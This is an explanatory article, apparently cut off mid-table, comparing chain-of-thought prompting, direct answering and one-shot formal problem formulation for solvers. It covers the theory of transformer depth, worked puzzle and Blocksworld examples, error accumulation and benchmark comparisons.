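# Chain-of-thought prompting, direct answering and one-shot problem formulation on planning and puzzle tasks

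## Three ways to put a problem to a language model

Chain-of-thought prompting, direct answering and one-shot problem formulation are three ways of using a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to solve a problem. In direct answering, the model gives the solution without writing out any reasoning first. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before the answer. In one-shot formulation, the model translates the problem into a formal notation in a single pass, and a separate program searches for the solution. The choice matters most for problems whose steps depend on one another, such as fitting meetings into several calendars, solving a logic puzzle or planning the moves that rearrange a stack of blocks. It also affects cost, since a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before a one-word answer.

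### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token can be a word, but also part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, as Sebastian Raschka explains in *Next token prediction*. The model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule turns those scores into one choice, the chosen token joins the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Raschka, in *Autoregressive text generation*, follows one turn of this loop from the prompt "Every effort moves you". If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

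p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on tokens the model has already written. So if the model writes forty tokens of working before its answer, it predicts the last token of the answer from a different input and may produce a different token.

Those forty tokens can help because each one gives the model another round of computation. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of layers once for each new token. The number of layers is the same for a hard sum as for an easy one, so a model that must answer at once cannot spend more computation on the hard sum. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, partly blamed this limit for the trouble models then had with long addition and with predicting the output of code.

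Within one pass, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe written text as the only route back. A result from a late layer becomes a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass. Any long enough series of dependent steps has to use this route, so they call the chain of thought a form of working memory. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) compares transformers with the Turing machine, the textbook model of a general computer, which rewrites its own memory as it runs. A transformer has no rewritable memory, but intermediate tokens can supply one. The paper distinguishes the tokens of such an idealized machine from the sentences a real model writes, which may contain much that the task does not need.

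Nye and colleagues trained models on texts that make this memory easy to see. For 29 + 57, the text first repeats the sum with a carry of 0. The next line records a 6 and a carry of 1, because 9 + 7 = 16. Then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and the answer, 86, comes last. When the model reaches the tens column, it can read the carry from the text instead of keeping it in its internal activations. The researchers also expected that writing a definite digit at each step would stop small internal errors from building up.

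*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tests whether models use the steps they write or whether the steps merely accompany an answer that forms elsewhere. The researchers changed an intermediate value in the text and checked whether the result changed to match. On both of their tasks it often did, much as changing a variable halfway through a program changes the program's output. This is good evidence that models can use written values in this way, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary, wordier chain they use like this.

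### Direct answers, chains of thought and reasoning models

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT*, define the direct answer and the chain of thought (often shortened to CoT) by the form of the reply. A direct answer contains only the answer, such as the number 1854, which a model might write as the two tokens "185" and "4". A chain of thought also contains other tokens, as in "1856 minus 2 equals 1854". A small program then extracts the answer from either kind of reply. A model asked for an immediate answer may start explaining anyway, so Sprague and colleagues measured how far into each reply the answer came, to check that their direct prompts produced it early.

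There are two common ways to get an ordinary model to produce a chain of thought. One is to show it worked examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a problem about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. In a standard prompt, the example gives only the answer, 11. In a chain-of-thought prompt, it first works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the standard example, the model answered 27. After the worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. For most of their arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues used the same eight worked examples, which they wrote by hand.

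The other way needs no examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. They then sent the question and the reasoning back to the model with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a number in a readable format. They used the same opening sentence for arithmetic, puzzles about shuffled objects and questions about dates.

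Wei and colleagues also tested which feature of the chain of thought improves accuracy. In one variant, the model wrote only a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. In another, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Both scored about as well as direct answering, so neither extra tokens alone nor reasoning that came too late to influence the answer was enough. In a third, the model wrote only the equation before answering. This barely helped on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, but it did help on problems of one or two steps, where the equation is easy to read off the question. The models tested date from 2022 and are far weaker than current ones, but the logic of the comparison still holds.

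Writers sometimes distinguish chain of thought from the scratchpad, Nye and colleagues' term for written intermediate steps. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a scratchpad is a workspace for storing and reusing intermediate results, while a chain of thought lists them one after another. The difference matters little when comparing either with direct answering, because in both the model writes out its working before it answers.

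A reasoning model needs neither examples nor an instruction, because its developer has trained it to write a long reasoning trace before it answers. The developer usually does this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result. Korbak and colleagues point out that this training does not normally grade the trace. The trace changes only because some traces lead to better answers. It can therefore be unpleasant to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a predecessor whose traces were hard to follow and mixed languages. DeepSeek addressed this by first training the new model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning.

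Reasoning models complicate the comparison with direct answering because users cannot switch off the reasoning in some of them. The reasoning trace may also be hidden. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that users see a model-written summary, not the raw chain of thought. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, found the same limit in the APIs of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, so they studied models whose full traces they could read.

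### Formulating a problem, and two meanings of "one-shot"

In direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting, the model has to find the solution itself. In a formulation, the model writes a formal description of what would count as a solution. Sprague and colleagues write this as S = f(q), where q is the question in ordinary language and S is its formal version. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to formal problems, then computes the answer, solve(S). Researchers call the model a formalizer when it writes the formal version and a solver when it looks for the answer itself.

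*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides solving a problem into parsing the text, planning the steps that lead to an answer, and executing those steps. This scheme also covers an intermediate method, in which the model writes an ordinary program. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) uses this method, having models write Python and leaving the arithmetic to the interpreter.

| Method | Parsing | Planning | Execution |
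|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Model, without writing | Model, without writing | Model, without writing |
| Chain-of-thought | Model, in words | Model, in words | Model, in words |
| Program | Model, in code | Model, in code | Interpreter |
| Formulation for a solver | Model, in formal notation | Solver | Solver |

Amonkar and colleagues call an ordinary program imperative because it specifies how to find a solution, and a statement for a solver declarative because it specifies only what counts as a solution. They treat both as formalization, because a program can also search for a solution. If the model writes a Python loop that tries every seating order, Python runs the search, but the model had to design it.

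A formulation is one-shot if the model writes the complete statement in one pass, before any solving, and does not revise it. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) contains a typical prompt. The researchers tell the model it is an expert in Z3, a widely used solver, give it the problem with all its constraints and the available actions, and ask for Python code that calls Z3 and prints a plan in a fixed format. They also test a two-step version, in which the model first writes code for the problem without the extra constraint and then receives that code back with a request to add the constraint. This version is not one-shot, and neither is a procedure in which the model corrects its code after an error message.

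"One-shot" also has an older and more common meaning in this field, which concerns the number of examples in a prompt. It goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, reprints that paper's illustration. The prompt contains an instruction to translate English into French, one example ("sea otter" with "loutre de mer"), and then the word "cheese". It is one-shot because it contains one example; a zero-shot prompt contains none, and a few-shot prompt contains several. To avoid confusion, "one-example prompt" is the better name for this, and "one-shot formulation" can be kept for a problem statement written in one pass. A request written in one pass that includes one example is both.

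### One puzzle in three forms

Ann, Bob, Cy and Dee sit in chairs 1 to 4, numbered from left to right. Ann is immediately left of Bob, Dee is somewhere left of Ann, and Cy is not at an end. Who sits where? This puzzle is a slightly larger version of one that Amonkar and colleagues use to illustrate their definitions.

A direct answer would contain only the order "Dee, Cy, Ann, Bob", which happens to be right. If the model had written "Cy, Dee, Ann, Bob" instead, the reply would have looked just as confident, and a reader would have had to check it against the conditions to notice that Cy is at an end.

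A chain of thought might run as follows. Dee is left of Ann, so Ann is not in chair 1. Bob is right of Ann, so Ann is not in chair 4. Suppose Ann is in chair 2. Then Bob is in chair 3 and Dee is in chair 1, which leaves Cy in chair 4, but the rules don't allow Cy at an end. So Ann is in chair 3 and Bob is in chair 4. Cy can't be in chair 1, so Cy is in chair 2 and Dee is in chair 1. The order is Dee, Cy, Ann, Bob. Each step builds on conclusions already written down, and a reader can check it.

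For a formulation, the model treats the puzzle as a constraint satisfaction problem: a problem that asks for values of several variables that together break none of a list of rules. The variables here are the chair numbers A, B, C and D. In Python code for Z3, the statement looks like this:

```
from z3 import *
A, B, C, D = Ints("A B C D")
s = Solver()
s.add([And(1 <= v, v <= 4) for v in (A, B, C, D)])
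s.add(Distinct(A, B, C, D))
s.add(B == A + 1)        # Ann immediately left of Bob
s.add(D < A)             # Dee somewhere left of Ann
s.add(C != 1, C != 4)    # Cy not at an end
print(s.check(), s.model())
```

This code does not contain the seating order. Z3, developed by Microsoft Research, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. It looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetical formulas true together. It either returns such values, reports that none exist, or stops without an answer, for instance when time runs out. Of the 24 orders in which four people can sit, only D = 1, C = 2, A = 3, B = 4 satisfies this statement.

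### A wrong statement that runs

Now suppose the model misses the word "immediately" and writes A < B instead of B == A + 1. The code is still valid and Z3 still finds a solution, but two orders now fit. One is correct, and the other is Dee, Ann, Cy, Bob, which puts Cy between Ann and Bob. Z3 may return either, and it gives no error message if it returns the wrong one, because those values also satisfy every formula in the code. Ye and colleagues state that a solver's answer is correct with respect to the specification the model wrote, but that specification may not match the puzzle.

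*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes such mistakes by comparing the set of solutions that the true problem allows with the set that the model's version allows. In the example, the true set has one member and the model's set has two, so the solver can return a solution that the true problem rules out. If the model's version had instead been too strict, putting Dee immediately left of Ann, then Dee, Ann and Bob would fill three neighboring chairs and Cy would have to sit at an end. The solver would then report that no solution exists, which at least makes the mistake visible. When a problem has many acceptable solutions, a version that is slightly too strict may do no harm, unless the task is to find the best solution and the extra rule excludes it.

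The solver can sometimes flag the ambiguity left by the missing "immediately". Ye and colleagues accept an answer only if it follows from the statement in every case, and their system reports an ambiguity when several solutions remain. If the question is who sits in chair 2, the faulty statement gives Cy in one order and Ann in the other, so the system can decline to answer. But if the question is who sits in chair 1, the answer is Dee in both orders, so the system answers correctly and nobody notices the fault. The check is even less useful for a meeting with several possible times, because more than one solution is expected.

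Mistakes of this kind turn up regularly in tests. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) distinguishes constraints that a program leaves out from those it states wrongly, as in the chair example, and reports that the wrong ones were much more common. Letting models revise their code removed most of the syntax errors, but wrong constraints were harder to fix because the solver's error messages do not reveal them. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls the result "runnable-but-wrong" and documents it in three notations, including the one that researchers use for planning.

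### Planning problems

The solution to a planning problem is a sequence of actions. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of such a problem: a set of possible states of the world, a starting state, a set of goal states, a set of actions, and a function f that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Each action has preconditions. A plan a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is valid if, beginning from the starting state, each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and all the goal conditions hold at the end.

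Blocksworld is the classic example. Blocks stand in stacks on a table, an arm moves one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top can move or receive another block. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a tower of five blocks, from top to bottom b5, b3, b4, b2, b1, and asked for an arrangement with b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1. GPT-4 replied with six moves. The first three correctly put b5 on the table, b3 on b5 and b4 on the table. The fourth fails because it puts b2 on b5, which already has b3 on top. Putting b2 on the table instead would make the plan correct.

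The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the usual notation for such problems and splits each one into two files. The domain file lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, and stays the same for every Blocksworld problem. The problem file specifies the blocks, the starting state and the goal. A classical planner reads both files and searches for a plan. In *LLM+P*, a human expert supplies the domain file and the model writes only the problem file, which is much less work than writing both.

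GPT-4 made mistakes even in writing the PDDL file when it had no example to follow. Its file for the five-block tower looked like proper PDDL, but it contained an invented term, "empty", and omitted that b1 is on the table. After the researchers added one example problem and its PDDL file to the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner could solve. This request was one-shot in both senses, because the prompt contained one example and GPT-4 formulated the problem in one attempt.

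Checking a finished solution is much easier than finding one. To check a plan, a program carries out the actions one by one, testing the preconditions at each step and the goal at the end. To check a solution to a constraint problem, it tests the proposed values against each rule, or compares them with an answer key if only one solution exists. The checker must work from the original problem. If it used the model's own formulas, it would approve the order Dee, Ann, Cy, Bob, which breaks the puzzle's actual rules.

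### A short history

These methods appeared within about four years. In 2021 Nye and colleagues showed that models could do long addition and follow program execution far better if they wrote down the intermediate states. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues prompted very large models with worked examples in ordinary language. That May, Kojima and colleagues found that one sentence could replace the examples, raising accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. Others soon began to use separate software to do the solving. Gao and colleagues used a Python interpreter in November 2022, Liu and colleagues a classical planner in April 2023, and Ye and colleagues Z3 a month later. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after which long written reasoning no longer depended on the prompt. Amonkar and colleagues observe that the models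 now used to write formal statements are often reasoning models, so a formulation written in a single pass may follow a very long reasoning trace.

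## What theory says written steps and formal statements can save

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before its first answer token. A longer question gives it more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. If the model can write T tokens before answering, the longest series of dependent operations it can perform grows with T. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe this as an increase in the model's "effective depth".

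### A problem that needs depth

Suppose a model must work out the final order of five cups in a row after n rearrangements, such as "swap the first and the third". A model allowed to write out its steps can record the order after each rearrangement, using only the previous record and the next instruction. A model that answers directly has to combine all n rearrangements within a fixed number of layers. Adding n numbers is easier to do in parallel because their order doesn't matter, so one layer can total many of them together. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use the cup problem, in the abstract form of permutations of five elements, as an example of an inherently serial task.

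Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve if they may use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. The cup problem belongs to the class NC¹, which allows circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, the cup problem is one of them, and no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve it for lists of every length without a chain of thought.

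Feng and colleagues prove the same about evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. Under the same assumption, any transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width fails at some problem size if it must answer directly. But if it can write out its steps, five layers are enough to produce a correct derivation for the arithmetic and four for the equations, with a width that doesn't grow with the problem. They also construct transformers that use written steps for dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller overlapping ones in order and reusing their answers.

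### How much each written step adds

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) study how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little (logarithmic) memory |
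| About n | Everything a finite automaton can, including the cup problem |
| About n² | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li and colleagues' proof shows why such a short chain adds little. If a model given an input of length n writes log₂ n tokens, each a 0 or a 1, only n different chains are possible, and a shallow circuit can try them all at once.

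The table is based on a comparison with the Turing machine. With t written tokens, a transformer can reproduce t steps of the machine, and the machine can reproduce the transformer's t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps. The square arises because the transformer attends to all the earlier tokens when it produces each new one. The proof that a transformer can reproduce the machine's steps assumes an idealized transformer. Its internal numbers become slightly more precise as the text gets longer, each attention head divides its attention equally among the positions it selects, and its masking and normalization differ a little from common practice. The upper limits on what a transformer can compute hold without the special attention, masking and normalization.

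Li and colleagues assume that the model's numbers have a fixed precision, as on real hardware. This makes a model without written steps even weaker. For long enough inputs, it can't determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. With T written tokens, however, it can reproduce any circuit of T gates by writing one token per gate. For each gate, the model looks up the two inputs in the text, computes the output and writes it down. The theorem allows different weights for each input length, so it does not show that a single model can handle every length.

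*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that for any reasonable budget of r steps, at least as large as the input, and any ε above zero, some problems can be solved with about r¹⁺ᵋ steps but not with r. Even an increase from n to n¹·⁰¹ steps, where n is the input size, makes more problems solvable. The proof establishes that such problems exist but does not identify a familiar puzzle among them.

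Researchers have proved minimum chain lengths for particular tasks. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that, in models where each attention head reads a single position, chains for multiplication, finding a median and the even-or-odd question must grow at least in proportion to the input. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves linear bounds for other tasks, including graph reachability, in a model that limits how much information each prediction can draw from earlier tokens. Much larger bounds are out of reach for now, because a proof that some puzzle needs a chain of quadratic length would also prove that Turing machines need more than linear time for it. Such proofs have been extremely hard to find even for NP-complete problems, a large family with no known fast algorithm. So theory can't yet give a useful minimum number of tokens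 for, say, a ten-block planning problem.

### What a theorem about weights leaves open

All the positive results show only that some set of weights can perform the computation. Training may never find those weights, and even if training finds them, a prompt may not trigger the procedure. According to Feng and colleagues, how prompts trigger a chain of thought and how models generalize from examples are both open questions.

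The negative results cover every choice of weights, but only for large enough inputs, so they can be weak in practice. In the cup problem, for example, a model could combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ n rounds. A list of 1,000 rearrangements would take ten rounds, and large models have many more than ten layers. The theorem shows that no single fixed model can solve lists of every length, but a model might still answer a puzzle of ordinary size correctly without written steps.

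The theorems treat the answer as a single token, but a plan is a series of moves. A model that writes a twelve-move plan directly makes a new pass for every token, and each pass can use the moves already written. The model still has to choose its first move without writing any working, so the limit applies most strongly to that move.

Small experiments suggest that training can find suitable weights, at least when the training data includes the steps. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on up to a million examples of each of four tasks. Three-layer models that wrote out steps were nearly perfect, while models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60 percent accuracy, even with five layers. The models that wrote steps also handled arithmetic expressions slightly longer than any in training. On the cup problem, Li and colleagues found that models without written steps mostly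 scored about 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing among five positions.

A chain also gives the model more information during training, which alone might explain the difference. Li and colleagues therefore trained another group of models to predict the same intermediate values without feeding them back as text. This helped somewhat, but on the three serial tasks the models that wrote their steps did better, particularly when they had few layers. The benefit thus came at least partly from reusing written results. Each model was purpose-built and learned only one task, so the experiments support the mechanism but don't predict how accurate a large general model would be.

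### Learning a rule from worked examples

Written steps may also help a model work out what to do from fewer examples. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) study this in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* using a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends on the current state and on chance. A problem starts in one of k states and passes through T steps. An idealized model receives n worked examples of the same sequence of operations. A direct example shows only the first and last states, while a chain-of-thought example also shows every state in between. In both cases, the model counts how often each state shown led to the next one shown and predicts the most frequent outcome.

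For direct inference, the number of examples needed is, up to a constant factor,

n ≈ log(k/δ) / (μ · Δ²)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of failure, μ is the probability of the rarest starting state, and Δ is the margin, the difference in probability between the most likely final state and the second most likely. When the margin is small, identifying the most likely final state from the counts takes many examples.

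If every step follows the same rule, an example with T written steps shows that rule T times, so the number of examples needed falls roughly as 1/T. If each step follows a different rule, an example shows each rule only once, and the number of examples needed rises slightly, with the logarithm of T, because the model must get all the rules right.

More noise hurts both methods, but it usually hurts direct inference more because it builds up between the first state and the last. Suppose there are two states and a rule that leads to the correct next state with probability 0.8 and to the other with probability 0.2. The margin is 0.6 for one step, but the end-to-end margin over five steps is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Since the formula divides by the square of the margin, direct inference needs about 60 times as many examples from this effect alone. A chain-of-thought example lets the model learn from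 single steps, where the margin is still 0.6. There are exceptions when the rules differ. Wang and colleagues construct a two-step case in which the smallest single-step margin is 0.2 and the end-to-end margin is 0.28.

They tested these predictions by giving language models artificial two-step tasks with 8 to 60 examples. One rule, for instance, added 1 to a number with probability 0.8 and otherwise subtracted 2. Chain-of-thought examples helped more when both steps used the same rule, and more when the noise was greater. When the steps used different rules, the examples sometimes gave no advantage. Similarly, on questions about the X-th largest city in the Y-th largest US state, the gain was larger when both rankings used population, or both used area, than when the question mixed the two.

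This account fits tasks where the question gives the sequence of operations, but in a planning problem, finding that sequence is the task. The account also assumes that taking the most likely step each time leads to the most likely final state.

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) offer another statistical explanation in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*. They argue that worked steps show the model how to split an unfamiliar task into simpler ones it mastered in pretraining, and they criticize the explanation from depth for ignoring the model's uncertainty about which task it faces. The two explanations are compatible because a model needs both enough computation and the right procedure.

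### When choosing the next step is the hard part

Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, separate choosing a step from carrying it out. They measure each part by its description length, the number of bits needed to write down what the model has to learn. By a standard result in learning theory, if two predictors fit the training data equally well, the one with the shorter description has a tighter guarantee on new cases, so it tends to need fewer examples.

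Kang and colleagues roughly model the predictor as a lookup table. If a word problem has N quantities that can each take K values, a table from questions to direct answers needs Kᴺ entries. With four quantities of ten possible values each, that is 10,000 entries, while a step that combines only two of them needs 100. Choosing the next step is also easy, because the predictor can pick any equation with just one unknown left. In their tests on GSM8K school word problems, a small model trained on 1,000 worked solutions beat the same model trained on 7,000 bare answers, although each worked solution contains more information than a bare answer.

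In Blocksworld, a chain of thought helps the model track the state but not choose the next move. The effects of a move are simple to describe, so the next state is easy to work out. But the best next move depends on where all the blocks are and where they have to go, and a table for that choice is enormous whether or not the model writes down the state after each move. Measured by the size of the table, chain-of-thought and direct answering are about equally hard to learn. Kang and colleagues cite a proof that finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-complete, so a small, fast rule that always chooses the best move is unlikely to exist.

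Tree search avoids the need for such a rule. In tree-of-thought, a program asks the model for several possible next steps, has it judge the results, and continues from the promising ones. The model can choose badly at first and still succeed, but the search uses much more computation. Kang and colleagues found that this worked far better than a single chain in the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. A model trained on 1,200 solutions failed every test game, with either direct answers or short chains. In Blocksworld, tree search was at first worse than direct answering because the models proposed illegal moves. It became the best method once the models had to explain why each move was allowed before proposing it.

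These tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all much weaker than current models, and a lookup table is a crude model of a neural network. On one dynamic programming task, direct answering caught up with chain-of-thought after enough training, which would not have happened with a pure lookup table. A short rule also solves Blocksworld if any valid plan is acceptable: put every block on the table, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up.

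A chain can also branch and backtrack. For a flight-planning task, Kang and colleagues had models write an entire search into one text, including the queue of cities still to explore. With GPT-3.5, this worked about as well as a search run by an outside program. A long reasoning trace can likewise contain dead ends and backtracking, as the seating puzzle's chain did with Ann in chair 2. The argument against short chains therefore doesn't apply to reasoning models, though their search still uses tokens.

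### The cost of errors

More steps also mean more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the answer. Two steps both succeed with probability p · p, three with p³, and n with

P(success) = pⁿ

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will get all the steps right about 90 percent of the time in a chain of 10, 50 percent in a chain of 69, and 37 percent in a chain of 100. To get all 100 steps right 90 percent of the time, it needs a per-step accuracy of about 99.9 percent.

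A wrong step doesn't always ruin the answer if the model can correct itself. If it repairs a fraction c of its errors before they do harm, the probability that a step ends up right rises from p to p + (1 − p)c. With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, that probability is 0.999, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37 percent to about 90 percent. This calculation assumes that the model never changes a right step to a wrong one. The model also needs some way to detect its mistakes, and an illegal move is easier to detect than a legal move that leads nowhere.

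Errors may also not be independent. A model that gets every step right on half of its problems and 98 percent of steps right on the other half would average 99 percent per step. It would solve about 57 percent of 100-step problems, because its errors cluster in the difficult half. The average success rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how a model will do on long problems.

A problem may have a best chain length, because solving it takes enough steps but each step risks an error. *Reasoning about Reasoning* describes a 2026 model in which accuracy rises as the task is split into smaller parts, then falls as errors accumulate. The paper also cites a finding that longer chains are associated with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific questions. Harder questions tend to produce longer chains, so that correlation alone doesn't show that length lowers accuracy.

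### Counting what a formulation saves

In Blocksworld, we can count how much work a model saves by leaving the search to a solver. The version in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has five kinds of basic fact: a block is clear, a block is on the table, the arm holds a block, the arm is empty, and one block is on another. With 10 blocks, the first three kinds give 10 facts each and the fourth gives one. Any of the 10 blocks can be on any of the other 9, which adds 90. The total is 121, or (n + 1)² for n blocks.

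When the arm is empty, 10 blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091 ways. There are 10! ways to put the blocks in a line, and choosing k − 1 of the 9 gaps cuts the line into k stacks. We divide by k! because it doesn't matter where on the table each stack stands. Summing over k = 1 to 10 gives the total.

| Blocks | Basic facts | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 | 36 | 501 |
| 10 | 121 | 58,941,091 |
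| 20 | 441 | about 3.3 × 10²⁰ |

Kang and colleagues get a larger count, 1.86 billion for 10 blocks, because they also distinguish the order in which a description lists the stacks. Jiang and colleagues' count is also larger because they use 2 to the power of the number of facts, which includes impossible combinations such as a block that is both on the table and in the arm.

Other planning domains follow the same general pattern. If each kind of fact involves at most r objects, the number of possible facts about n objects grows polynomially, no faster than nʳ, while the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of facts. The model only has to write down the facts that hold at the start and those the goal requires. For example, the problem of turning one tower of ten blocks into another has 12 starting facts and 10 goal facts.

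The number of arrangements overstates how hard it is to find a plan, since putting everything on the table first makes any goal reachable without search. The number matters more when the plan has to be short or the domain has no such rule. The solver can struggle too. Jiang and colleagues report that their solver often crashed or ran out of time on their largest problems, so they checked the models' formal statements against reference files instead.

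A formal statement can be too long to write out even if its length grows only polynomially. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one sentence describing 10,000 blocks, with all the even-numbered ones in one stack, becomes tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. They instead have the model write a short program that prints the statement. The program's length depends on the pattern in the description and hardly at all on the number of blocks.

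The count also doesn't show whether the facts are right. The formula for compounding errors applies to a formal statement as well as to a plan. Rebuilding the ten-block tower by way of the table takes up to 36 actions, counting each pick-up and put-down separately. At 99 percent accuracy per item, all 22 facts would be right about 80 percent of the time and all 36 actions about 70 percent, a modest difference. The larger advantage of a formulation is that each fact should be easier to get right than each action, because a fact usually restates one phrase of the description, while an action depends on the moves before it.

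Models still make mistakes when writing formal statements. When Jiang and colleagues analyzed errors by Qwen2.5-Coder, a model without reasoning training, 64 percent of the outputs had extra starting facts and 57 percent lacked part of the goal. If part of the goal is missing, as "immediately" was in the seating puzzle, the solver can return a valid answer to an easier problem than the one the user described.

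## Surveys and benchmark comparisons of step-by-step and direct prompts

Theoretical results show which problems written steps could help with. To test whether they do help, researchers give a model the same questions with two different prompts and compare the scores. The CoT gain is accuracy with chain-of-thought minus accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points, so it is negative when the model gets fewer questions right by writing out its reasoning.

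### The first gains

In their best-known result, from 2022, Wei and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on the school word problems in GSM8K. PaLM scored 18 percent when the eight examples in its prompt gave only answers and 57 percent when they included the working. The previous record was 55 percent, which OpenAI had set by training GPT-3 on such problems and using a second model to pick the best of many solutions. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters benefited little from the working, and small ones often did worse because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

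Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the model's score on GSM8K from 10.4 to 40.7 percent but did not improve its performance on commonsense questions.

Two years later, much smaller models could benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. Sprague and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on the same word problems. It scored 18.5 percent with direct answers and 85.4 percent with chain-of-thought. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 58.8 to 95.8 percent. This gain of 37 points was nearly the same as PaLM's, even though GPT-4o's direct answers were already about as accurate as PaLM's chain-of-thought answers. The comparison is rough because the 2024 prompts contained no examples.

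### A survey of 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues also asked whether such gains extend beyond arithmetic. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, kept the 516 that mentioned chain-of-thought at least twice, and found 110 that compared it with direct answering. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. If a paper tried several prompts of one kind, the researchers counted only the best of them. They left out systems that call external tools or query the model several times for one answer.

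The gain from chain-of-thought averaged 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the other categories, which range from translation to encyclopedic knowledge, models averaged 56.8 percent with chain-of-thought and 56.1 percent without. Some datasets in these categories showed large gains, but many of those also involve calculation or logic. One spatial task, for instance, requires the model to count the steps in a set of directions.

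Published comparisons cover only the tasks other researchers chose to test, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. The table gives averages over the 14 models for prompts without examples.

| Type of question | Direct answer (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
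| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

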